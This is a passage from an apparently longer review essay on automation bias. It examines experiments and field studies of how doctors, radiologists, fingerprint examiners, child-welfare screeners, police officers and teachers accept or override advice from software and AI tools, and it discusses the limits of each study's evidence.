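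This difference makes sense because, when the contrary evidence is already on the screen, people who follow the tool have probably seen it and trusted the tool anyway, so their opinion of the tool matters a great deal. When they have to search for the evidence, many never find it, whatever they think of the tool. A rule requiring an inspector to open the file would help if she would not otherwise have looked, but would do little if she reads the file and still believes the tool.

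### Evidence from practising professionals

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had 20 professional mammogram readers judge 60 sets of mammograms using software that marks suspicious areas. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose these so that the software was wrong about half of them. Another 19 readers judged the same sets without the software. The readers who had the software detected fewer cancers overall, and the gap was widest for the cancers it had failed to mark correctly. These readers seem to have taken the lack of a correct mark as a sign that the area was healthy. But the two groups were made up of different readers in separate studies, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap.

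A newer experiment avoided this problem by comparing readers with themselves. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (Taib and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong. This suggests the tool affected where they looked, although a reader can also look straight at a tumour and not recognise it. With only ten readers, the size of the drop is uncertain.

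In *The impact of human-technology cooperation and distributed cognition in forensic science*, Dror and colleagues (2012) found that a tool can mislead experts without giving a verdict. Police databases compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with stored prints and return a ranked list of candidates, which an examiner compares by eye. The researchers changed the position of the true match in these lists and gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists, each with 15 candidates, as part of their normal casework. The position of the match affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The software usually puts a match near the top, so examiners have good reason to expect one there, but in this study the expectation changed how they judged the prints themselves.

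Doctors who diagnose skin cancer also follow faulty advice. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) tested 302 people from 41 countries, most of them doctors. Seeing an AI system's probabilities for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. But when the researchers altered the output to favour a wrong diagnosis, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

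*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Correct advice greatly improved their chances of an accurate decision, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Some of this deference has little to do with machines. Gaube and colleagues (2021; also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The physicians may have deferred to advice when they were unsure, as they might with a colleague.

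In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested whether people check a tool's advice less when the tool is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from 44 CVs, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better tool spent less time and effort on the CVs and were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse tool.

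This is the best evidence for the attention account among professionals. It is sensible to check a better tool less often, and a recruiter might accept a few more errors to save time. But these recruiters reduced their effort so much that their assessments were less accurate with the better tool than with the worse one.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's advice can be harder to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can look again at the marked area, but a doctor who doubts a written diagnosis may have to work through the whole case.

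Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model in a randomised trial published in 2026 and first reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning.

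The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse reasoning than right advice does, even among doctors who have learned about AI's limits. No group worked without the model, so the trial can't show how much worse the doctors who got wrong advice did than they would have done alone. If right advice improved the comparison group's scores, that improvement accounts for some of the gap between the groups. But about 30% of the participants didn't consult the model, so the gap was probably larger among those who did.

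In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases more accurately when they saw a model's list of possible diagnoses, while specialists didn't improve. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased, so the main harm from bad answers in this study was the loss of the help that good answers would have provided. Researchers have also begun to test remedies, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 physicians.

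Physicians can also fail to benefit from language models that are right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, but didn't test, that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions.

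Both trials used written cases and models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence comes from such cases or other structured tasks. In its own experiment, doctors received spoken suggestions during simulated consultations, while they were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and they too showed signs of over-reliance. A newer model may give wrong advice less often, but if the attention account is right, doctors will also check its advice less.

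### How large the effect is

The most widely cited estimate is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. It comes from Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of 74 studies, although people sometimes credit it to Lyell and Coiera, who repeated it in 2017. The estimate combines only four of the 74 studies, all in healthcare, which compared people who received wrong advice from decision-support software with people who had no software.

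The figure is a relative increase. If reviewers working alone are wrong in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise their error rate to about 25%, not to 46%. It also applies only to cases where the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases. Without it, reviewers would make about 2 errors in those 10 cases, and with it about 2.5. The wrong advice therefore adds about half an error per 100 cases. Right advice in the other 90 cases would more than make up for this if it prevented just one of the 18 errors that reviewers would otherwise make there. (The example assumes that the tool's errors fall on cases of average difficulty. If they fall on hard cases, where reviewers make more errors anyway, the cost would be higher.)

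Many of the experiments with professionals found effects much larger than 26%. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the share of AI-missed cancers that readers also missed more than doubled, from 29% to 61%. An average of four older studies of decision-support software can't predict what will happen with a different tool on a different task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations, concluded that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort,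 which fits the idea that people save effort. They were also less likely to do so when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI, which fits the idea that people trust tools too much. The task was simple, though, so the experiment gives little indication of how a radiologist or judge would behave.

### Planted errors and simulated tools

Many of these experiments are unlike real work. In the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than one would expect from a tool in routine use. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI product, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Critics can reasonably doubt that such results apply to hospitals or courts.

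The high error rate in these experiments exaggerates the total harm, because a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases gives reviewers 15 times as many chances to accept a wrong answer as one that is wrong in 2%. But the experiments may understate the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept, because people who keep noticing errors become more careful. Goddard cites research by Sanchez (2006) suggesting that people rely less on automation that errs often and at random than on automation that has worked well for a long time. Some experimenters offset this extra caution by giving correct advice at the start, as the mammography researchers did for the first ten cases.

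People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. A good tool's errors are also rare, so a reviewer may miss a larger share of them. This is an inference from a simpler task, and the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment only partly supports it. In that experiment, the number of faults people caught depended on whether the system's reliability changed over time, and little on its average reliability.

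An invented example shows how a lower error rate could make reviewers worse at catching errors and still reduce harm. In an experiment, a tool is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and reviewers accept 40% of the wrong answers, or 12. In routine use, the tool is wrong in 2 of 100 cases and reviewers accept 80% of the wrong answers, or 1.6 on average. Reviewers are now much less likely to catch any given error, but far fewer errors get through. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second situation, while a patient whose cancer the tool missed would be worse off in it.

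Results also depend on which errors researchers choose. If they insert mistakes at random, some will be obvious, and reviewers will catch more of them than they would in practice. If they design plausible mistakes or select cancers that real software missed, reviewers will find them unusually hard. Comparing reviewers with and without the tool on the same cases corrects for much of this bias. In Taib and colleagues' comparison, readers working alone found most of the cancers the AI had missed.

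The effect of having nothing at stake is less clear. Volunteers may take less care than they would with a real patient, which would make over-reliance look worse than it is. But they know that researchers are watching them, and they may have more time and fewer interruptions than at work, which would make over-reliance look less serious than it is. In the experiments by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

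Legal liability can make professionals rely more on a tool. Goddard describes an experiment by Gomaa (2008) in which 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. When the risk of weak internal controls was also high, they relied on it more even as they became less confident in their judgements. An auditor who follows the aid can cite it in court if the decision turns out to be wrong.

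Professionals have also accepted errors from real tools in their everyday work. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Where the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians caught the other three-quarters or so of the errors, and the study can't show how many would have made the same mistake without the software.

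Tools in routine use can be wrong often. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. An experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong would understate how often a tool like this gives wrong advice.

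The best evidence that over-reliance needn't outweigh a tool's benefits comes from a large Swedish trial of breast screening described in the same review. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If relying on the AI had made radiologists miss many cancers, more cancers should have caused symptoms between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are totals for the whole programme, so radiologists may still have missed some cancers they would have found without the AI, while finding a larger number they would otherwise have missed.

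## The case that overriding a tool is often sound judgement

Researchers often describe professionals' rejection of a tool's advice as algorithm aversion, a term that makes it sound like a prejudice. One cause of aversion that Sunstein and Gaffe list is the belief that some human experts have knowledge an algorithm is unlikely to have or use. That belief is sometimes true, and a professional who overrules a tool may then be doing her job well rather than acting on a bias.

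### Three arguments for overruling a tool

One argument is that the reviewer has information the tool lacks. When someone tells a child-protection hotline in the United States that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to send an investigator, and some counties give them a risk score to help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado tool that uses several hundred facts about a household, mostly its past contact with child protection. The tool doesn't use the current allegation, because the text of the reports never reaches the state servers that compute the scores. A child whose family has no record will probably get a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse.

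*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) similarly criticizes risk assessments that overlook caseworkers' written notes on a family's circumstances. But it also reports that American caseworkers average less than two years in their positions and that their impressions of risk vary widely. Caseworkers may therefore weigh the facts poorly even when they have more of them than the tool does.

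Another argument is that the tool may predict something other than what the reviewer has to decide. The Colorado tool predicts whether child protection will remove a child from home within two years. The workers have to decide whether a visit now would help, and whether the law allows one. A family with a long record may get the highest score even when the caller describes nothing that state law counts as abuse or neglect. An investigator may also have visited recently. Of the children with the top score, 30% had received a visit in the previous year. A high score can therefore be an accurate forecast without justifying a visit. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, conclude that trusting a tool is different from following it in this kind of work.

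Professionals are also responsible for their decisions, yet many tools give a result without reasons. A doctor who recommends a biopsy owes the patient a better explanation than that a computer marked a spot for unknown reasons. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let doctors understand how medical AI reaches its recommendations, partly because examining the reasoning can help doctors improve their own practice.

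Responsibility is a weaker defence of any particular override than the other two arguments. Unexplained advice may still be right, and a patient whose cancer goes untreated does not benefit because the doctor can explain the decision. Explanations matter more if they help the reviewer tell right advice from wrong.

### When an override improves the decision

Information the tool lacks justifies an override only if the reviewer's overrides are right more often than the tool on the same cases. Suppose a tool gives the right answer on 850 of 1,000 hotline calls. In 100 of the calls, the caller mentions something that isn't in the family's records, and the tool gets only 60 of these right.

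One worker overrules the tool on all 100 calls. She corrects 40 errors and creates 60, so the number of right answers falls from 850 to 830. Her colleague overrules it only on the 40 calls where the new fact seems decisive. He corrects 24 errors and creates 16, which raises the total from 850 to 858.

Both workers had information the tool lacked, and both had good reason to think the tool was less reliable than usual on these calls. The first worker still made the decisions worse, because a tool that is right 60% of the time is right more often than someone who always gives the opposite answer. The second improved the decisions, even if he would have done worse than the tool had he made all 1,000 calls alone.

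How often an override has to be right also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If leaving an endangered child unvisited is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, a worker who orders visits against the tool's advice does more good than harm if more than one in ten of them finds a child in danger. A worker who cancels visits the tool recommends has to be right more than nine times in ten. An agency should decide how to weigh the two errors before it looks at the results, because almost any pattern of overrides looks sensible under some choice of weights.

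### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score for calls. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses records including welfare, criminal-justice and behavioural-health data to estimate how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. Workers see a score from 1 to 20, based on the child at highest risk. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, but workers can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

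Some time after the launch, it emerged that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the facts the tool used, so a family with past reports could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data.

The fault gave workers false scores for real reports of abuse, which no researcher could ethically do on purpose. As a result, some calls had the same displayed score but different correct scores. Workers who followed the display blindly would have investigated these calls at the same rate, whatever their correct scores.

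De-Arteaga and colleagues instead found that, among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the top scores, they showed little sign of correcting overestimates. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of faulty sentencing recommendations in Maryland that found the opposite pattern. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers who correct errors mainly in one direction may be acting on a view about which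 mistake is worse, rather than spotting the errors.

A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated families, because their records really were worse. The workers weren't ignoring the tool altogether, since they investigated 58% of calls above the mandatory threshold before the launch and 71% after it. But the increase seems to have included calls that the fault had given low scores, so high displayed scores can't fully explain it. Perhaps the tool's arrival made workers read the records more carefully.

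The study provides good evidence that reviewers can detect some errors, but these were unusually easy to detect. Workers could open the county's records and see the past reports that the tool had missed. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer workers would do as well. Many of a working tool's errors are different, because the prediction is wrong even though all the facts behind it are correct.

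De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when workers investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency went on to offer services to more than half of the underestimated families and to 15% of the others. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate, but it is not evidence about their decisions not to. Because of the selective-labels problem, the study can't show that the workers' overrides were right on average.

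### Later studies of child-welfare scores

Later research in Allegheny County examined whether workers made decisions fairer or more accurate by departing from the tool's score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats an analysis published earlier that year, using corrected data from the county. The researchers estimated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which cut the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1. Investigating fewer children overall would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat, but the ratio between the two rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16.

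A smaller gap doesn't show that the workers chose the right children. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers' for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

The researchers also doubted the measure, because an investigation can lead to a foster placement, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to test it. The workers also had aims other than predicting placements, and the researchers compared judging them on the tool's target to scoring them at "a game they are not actually playing". This is a reasonable defence against the charge that workers override the tool too much, but without an agreed outcome, nobody can show that their overrides are right either.

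The workers had reasons to doubt the tool besides the facts of each call. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes an earlier study in which call screeners received little information about how the Allegheny tool worked. They considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they made a game of working out together how it behaved. Their suspicion was not unreasonable, since the tool had displayed wrong scores.

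The Colorado trial comes closer to testing whether overrides are right. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random selection of families, teams of about five workers could see the risk score before deciding whether to investigate. The researchers used hospital records to measure harm, so their main outcome didn't depend on the agency's judgements.

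Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect that only just reached statistical significance. Yet the teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had the scores. Their meeting notes mentioned custody, siblings and changes in the family's situation slightly more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what the new allegation added.

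The teams chose not to investigate some children who got the top score of 20. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average if the teams couldn't see the score, compared with about 0.1 if they could. Access to the tool seems to have made workers better at choosing which high-scoring children not to investigate, although a difference of this size would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

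Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the tool, including that no child would have been worse off for losing a visit from the workers. When they assumed realistic benefits from an investigation, workers with the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that workers and tool together would outperform automation, but their results more firmly support the weaker claim that letting workers depart from the score did no detectable harm.

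The Colorado finding may not hold for other professionals. The Colorado workers knew what went into the score and had trained with examples of when not to follow it. They also had to reach unanimous decisions, whereas a judge or radiologist often decides alone. The bail judges whose overrides raised misconduct also had information the tool lacked, but most of them used it badly.

### Radiologists who questioned AI results and radiologists who didn't

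The argument from responsibility implies that professionals will set aside advice they can't explain. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The radiologists worked in three departments, which diagnosed lung cancer, breast cancer and delays in children's bone growth. In each department, they formed their own opinion before looking at an AI tool's result. None of the three tools gave reasons, and each disagreed with the radiologists in most of the observed cases.

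Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI results. When the tool marked a spot they hadn't noticed, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the surrounding tissue and compared older scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The breast radiologists usually glanced at a disputed mark and dismissed it. The bone-age radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and rarely changed their minds.

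Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference:

- **Usefulness.** Lung radiologists worried about missing small growths hidden behind ribs, and they thought the tool covered this weakness. Breast radiologists complained that theirs kept marking harmless scars and calcium deposits.
- **Time.** Breast radiologists assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each.
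- **Evidence to check against.** A lung scan contains many detailed images that a radiologist can examine from different angles. The bone-age radiologists had one X-ray and a textbook with a standard image for each year of age, so they had no way to check a result such as "11 years 8 months".

The researchers studied only three departments, so they couldn't separate these causes. But the lack of reasons can't explain the difference, because it was common to all three departments. One lung radiologist asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?", yet the lung department used its tool the most. Responsibility led radiologists there to check the advice instead of discarding it.

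Published studies had found that all three tools performed about as well as radiologists, but two departments still made little use of them. This doesn't fit the view of a leader of AI research at the hospital, who thought that users need no explanation if they can see that a tool performs well.

Quick dismissals weren't always careless. One breast radiologist ignored a mark because earlier scans showed that the mass had been there for years. In other cases, radiologists rejected a result because they couldn't work out where it came from. Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether ignoring the AI helped patients, because the radiologists seldom learned the patients' long-term outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more breast imaging because of an area that the AI hadn't marked. A week later, a colleague judged the area benign from the new images.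 The AI may have been right not to mark it, but nobody had the long-term results to confirm that.

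## The case that reviewers accept advice that fits what they expect

A reviewer may follow a tool's advice on one case and overrule it on the next, depending on whether the advice matches what the reviewer already believes or expects. Researchers call this selective adherence. Suppose a judge believes that burglars usually reoffend. She accepts a high risk score for a burglar and dismisses a low one, whether the score comes from a tool or a colleague. She relies too much on the advice when the high score is wrong and too little when the low score is right. An average over all her cases would hide this pattern, because she would seem to give advice moderate weight.

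### Stereotypes and police intuition

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc as a first test of whether tools sway public decision-makers in this way. In the first experiment, Dutch participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, but again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

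Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence only in those two experiments, whose participants were members of the public who don't make such decisions for a living. When they repeated the design with civil servants, in the version they published in 2023, they found none. They ran this third experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and they suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

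Selten and colleagues asked 124 Dutch police officers to read up to three descriptions of a crime and choose which of two locations to cover as the suspects fled. A mock AI system recommended one. In a cash-machine robbery, for example, one location was near a motorway entrance. Officers interviewed beforehand had said that such robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the location that officers would expect, and whether it gave a reason.

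Officers' trust averaged about 5.3 for the expected recommendations and 4.9 for the unexpected ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Giving a reason for the recommendation made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues concluded that officers trust and follow AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

There is little evidence that officers follow such recommendations more often. The article shows that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but it doesn't report the share who followed each kind. By its model, the difference in trust would raise the chance of following a recommendation only from about 57% to 59%. The real gap may be larger, because an officer who ignored the AI would still be counted as following it whenever it picked the place he would have chosen anyway. A fifth group of officers chose without a recommendation and could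 have shown how often this happens, but the researchers left that group out because it didn't bear on their registered hypotheses.

The researchers also didn't record each officer's own choice before showing the recommendation, and instead used the interviews to decide which location officers would expect. Participants rated the expected recommendations as closer to their own judgement, so the interviews were a reasonable guide on average. But if robbers do flee by motorway, officers who trust that recommendation more are showing good judgement, and the experiment had no correct answers to check this against.

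### False confirmation among clinicians

Doctors can also stick to a first opinion without any tool. Selten and colleagues cite research by Mendel and colleagues (2011) on why psychiatrists keep to wrong preliminary diagnoses. A tool could make this worse if its advice matches the doctor's mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues examined this kind of false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), again using pathology experts' estimates of tumour cell percentages. The more closely an AI recommendation matched an expert's own flawed estimate, the more closely the expert's answer aligned with the recommendation. Time pressure seemed to weaken this relationship.

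This design has an advantage over the police experiment, because the researchers knew what each expert thought without the AI. But some experts would agree with the AI even if it had no influence on them. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and a pathologist and the AI both estimate 45%. If she ignores the AI and repeats her first estimate, she will match its advice. To show that the AI made her more likely to repeat her mistake, researchers would have to compare her with experts who read the image a second time without the AI.

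False confirmation is also easy to overlook because it doesn't count as a negative consultation, in which the AI overturns a correct first judgement. For example, a pathologist might be about to ask for a second opinion on her mistaken estimate, but sign the report because the AI agrees with her.

### When agreement is a good reason to accept advice

Reviewers who prefer advice that matches their own view are not necessarily biased. In an invented example, an inspector working alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a tool gets 70 right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62 cases and are right on 56 of those, or about 90%. On the other 38 cases, the inspector is right 24 times and the tool 14 times. If she has no further information about those cases, she does best by accepting every recommendation she agrees with and rejecting the rest.

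To an observer, this policy looks like extreme selective adherence. It gives the reviewer the same 80 right answers she would have reached alone. The tool can still help her, because she can recheck the 38 cases where it disagrees with her.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the tool and the reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong on all 20 cases that the inspector gets wrong, and on 10 others. They will now agree on 90 cases and be right on 70 of them, or 78%, so agreement should not make her any more confident than she was before. Reviewers may not adjust for this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists in an experiment treated the AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. Someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent will find agreement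 too reassuring. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

To separate sensible agreement from bias, researchers need to record what each reviewer thinks about a case, and how confidently, before showing the advice. They also need the correct answers and a measure of how often the reviewer and the tool are wrong on the same cases, to calculate how much weight their agreement should carry. If the suspected bias concerns a group of people or a kind of adviser, researchers also need to measure reviewers' expectations of that group or kind of adviser beforehand.

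With those measurements, researchers can look for responses to advice that its accuracy can't justify. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of an infection, and a tool gives the right answer for 80% of infected patients and 80% of healthy ones. A positive result should raise her estimate to 80%, and a negative result should lower it to 20%. If she moves to 80% after a positive result but only to 40% after a negative one, she is giving the positive result too much weight relative to the negative one. Huang and colleagues collected before-and-after judgements like these from their Danish physicians. However, asking for a first judgement may make people more reluctant to change their answer, because they have already committed to it.

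### Greek teachers and wrong scores

Reviewers can also respond differently to harsh advice than to generous advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the score came from a colleague or from an AI system.

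The suggested score was always wrong. Each piece of work had five parts, and a checklist showed which were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was, so it deserved 2. Teachers entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the correct one.

| Suggested score | Correct score | Average error, colleague label | Average error, AI label |
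|---|---|---|---|
| **5, too harsh** | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| **5, too lenient** | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

*Errors are in points out of 10. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have an error of 3.*

When the suggested score was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if the suggestion was labeled as AI. That figure adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference is about 14%. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50, so the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 36%.

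When the suggested score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. This estimate was much less precise than the one for harsh scores, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an equally large effect remains possible. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes teachers as significantly less likely to correct a harsh score from an AI. However, the main measure was the size of the remaining error, so we can't tell how many more teachers left the score alone. The average could be the same whether a few more teachers made no correction or many made slightly smaller ones.

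Teachers also ended up closer to the correct grade, on average, when the suggested scores were too harsh than when they were too lenient, under both labels. With the AI label, the average error was 53% of the planted error in the harsh version and 60% in the lenient version. With the colleague label, the figures were 46% and 64%, so the difference was smaller with the AI label. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the suggested score, because a generous marker would tend to give weak work too many points even without advice. No group graded the work without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from the suggestion.

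The AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points, but its effect among teachers of science, technology and mathematics was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was also clear among younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees, but not among older teachers or those with only a first degree. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these group differences are uncertain. They suggest that teachers may defer more to algorithms where marking criteria are ambiguous, although the checklist in this experiment gave a definite answer in every subject.

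### Whether the teachers took strictness for competence

The teachers may have accepted harsh AI scores because the scores matched their own standards. If so, the label should have mattered most to strict markers. Each teacher had graded a sample exercise before the experiment, and the label's effect did not differ significantly between those who graded it more strictly and those who graded it more leniently. This is some evidence against the explanation, but one exercise is a crude measure of strictness, and nobody recorded what the teachers thought of the work they were scoring before they saw the suggested score. The teachers might also have expected an AI system to mark strictly, which would be a belief about the adviser rather than the student.

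Goulas and colleagues propose instead that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." If so, the content of the advice would matter even when it didn't match what teachers already believed. A generous teacher who expected a high score might still defer to a harsh AI because it seemed rigorous.

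To test this, the researchers asked teachers, after grading, to rate the source of the score from −5 to +5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on grading error each rating explained. For ability, they multiplied the difference in perceived ability between the two labels by the change in grading error associated with higher perceived ability.

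In the harsh version, ratings of ability accounted for 0.22 points (73%) of the 0.30-point effect, and ratings of responsibility for 0.14 points (47%). These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap, so they can't be treated as separate causes. In the lenient version, teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on all five qualities. The analysis linked those lower ratings to smaller errors, which would mean that teachers corrected a lenient AI more because they thought less of it.

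However, the account of the harsh version is inconsistent. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers thought the source was more able when it was labelled as AI, which led them to leave more of the error in place. They also write that teachers rated the human as more able in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the score was harsh. If the second statement is right, the positive result for ability would mean that teachers left larger errors when they thought the source was less able, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

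Another explanation, suggested by the ratings, is that teachers may have corrected a harsh colleague more firmly because the score seemed unkind or careless, and reacted less to the same score from a machine. Teachers thought better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, but their opinion of the AI did not change, so strictness seems to have damaged the colleague's reputation more than it improved the AI's.

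None of these explanations is well established. Teachers rated the source after grading, so those who had left a low score in place may have rated its source more highly to justify their decision. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive. A direct test would vary the source's record of accuracy and measure whether teachers defer more to a strict adviser than to a lenient one with the same record.

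### Distrust of AI and deference to it

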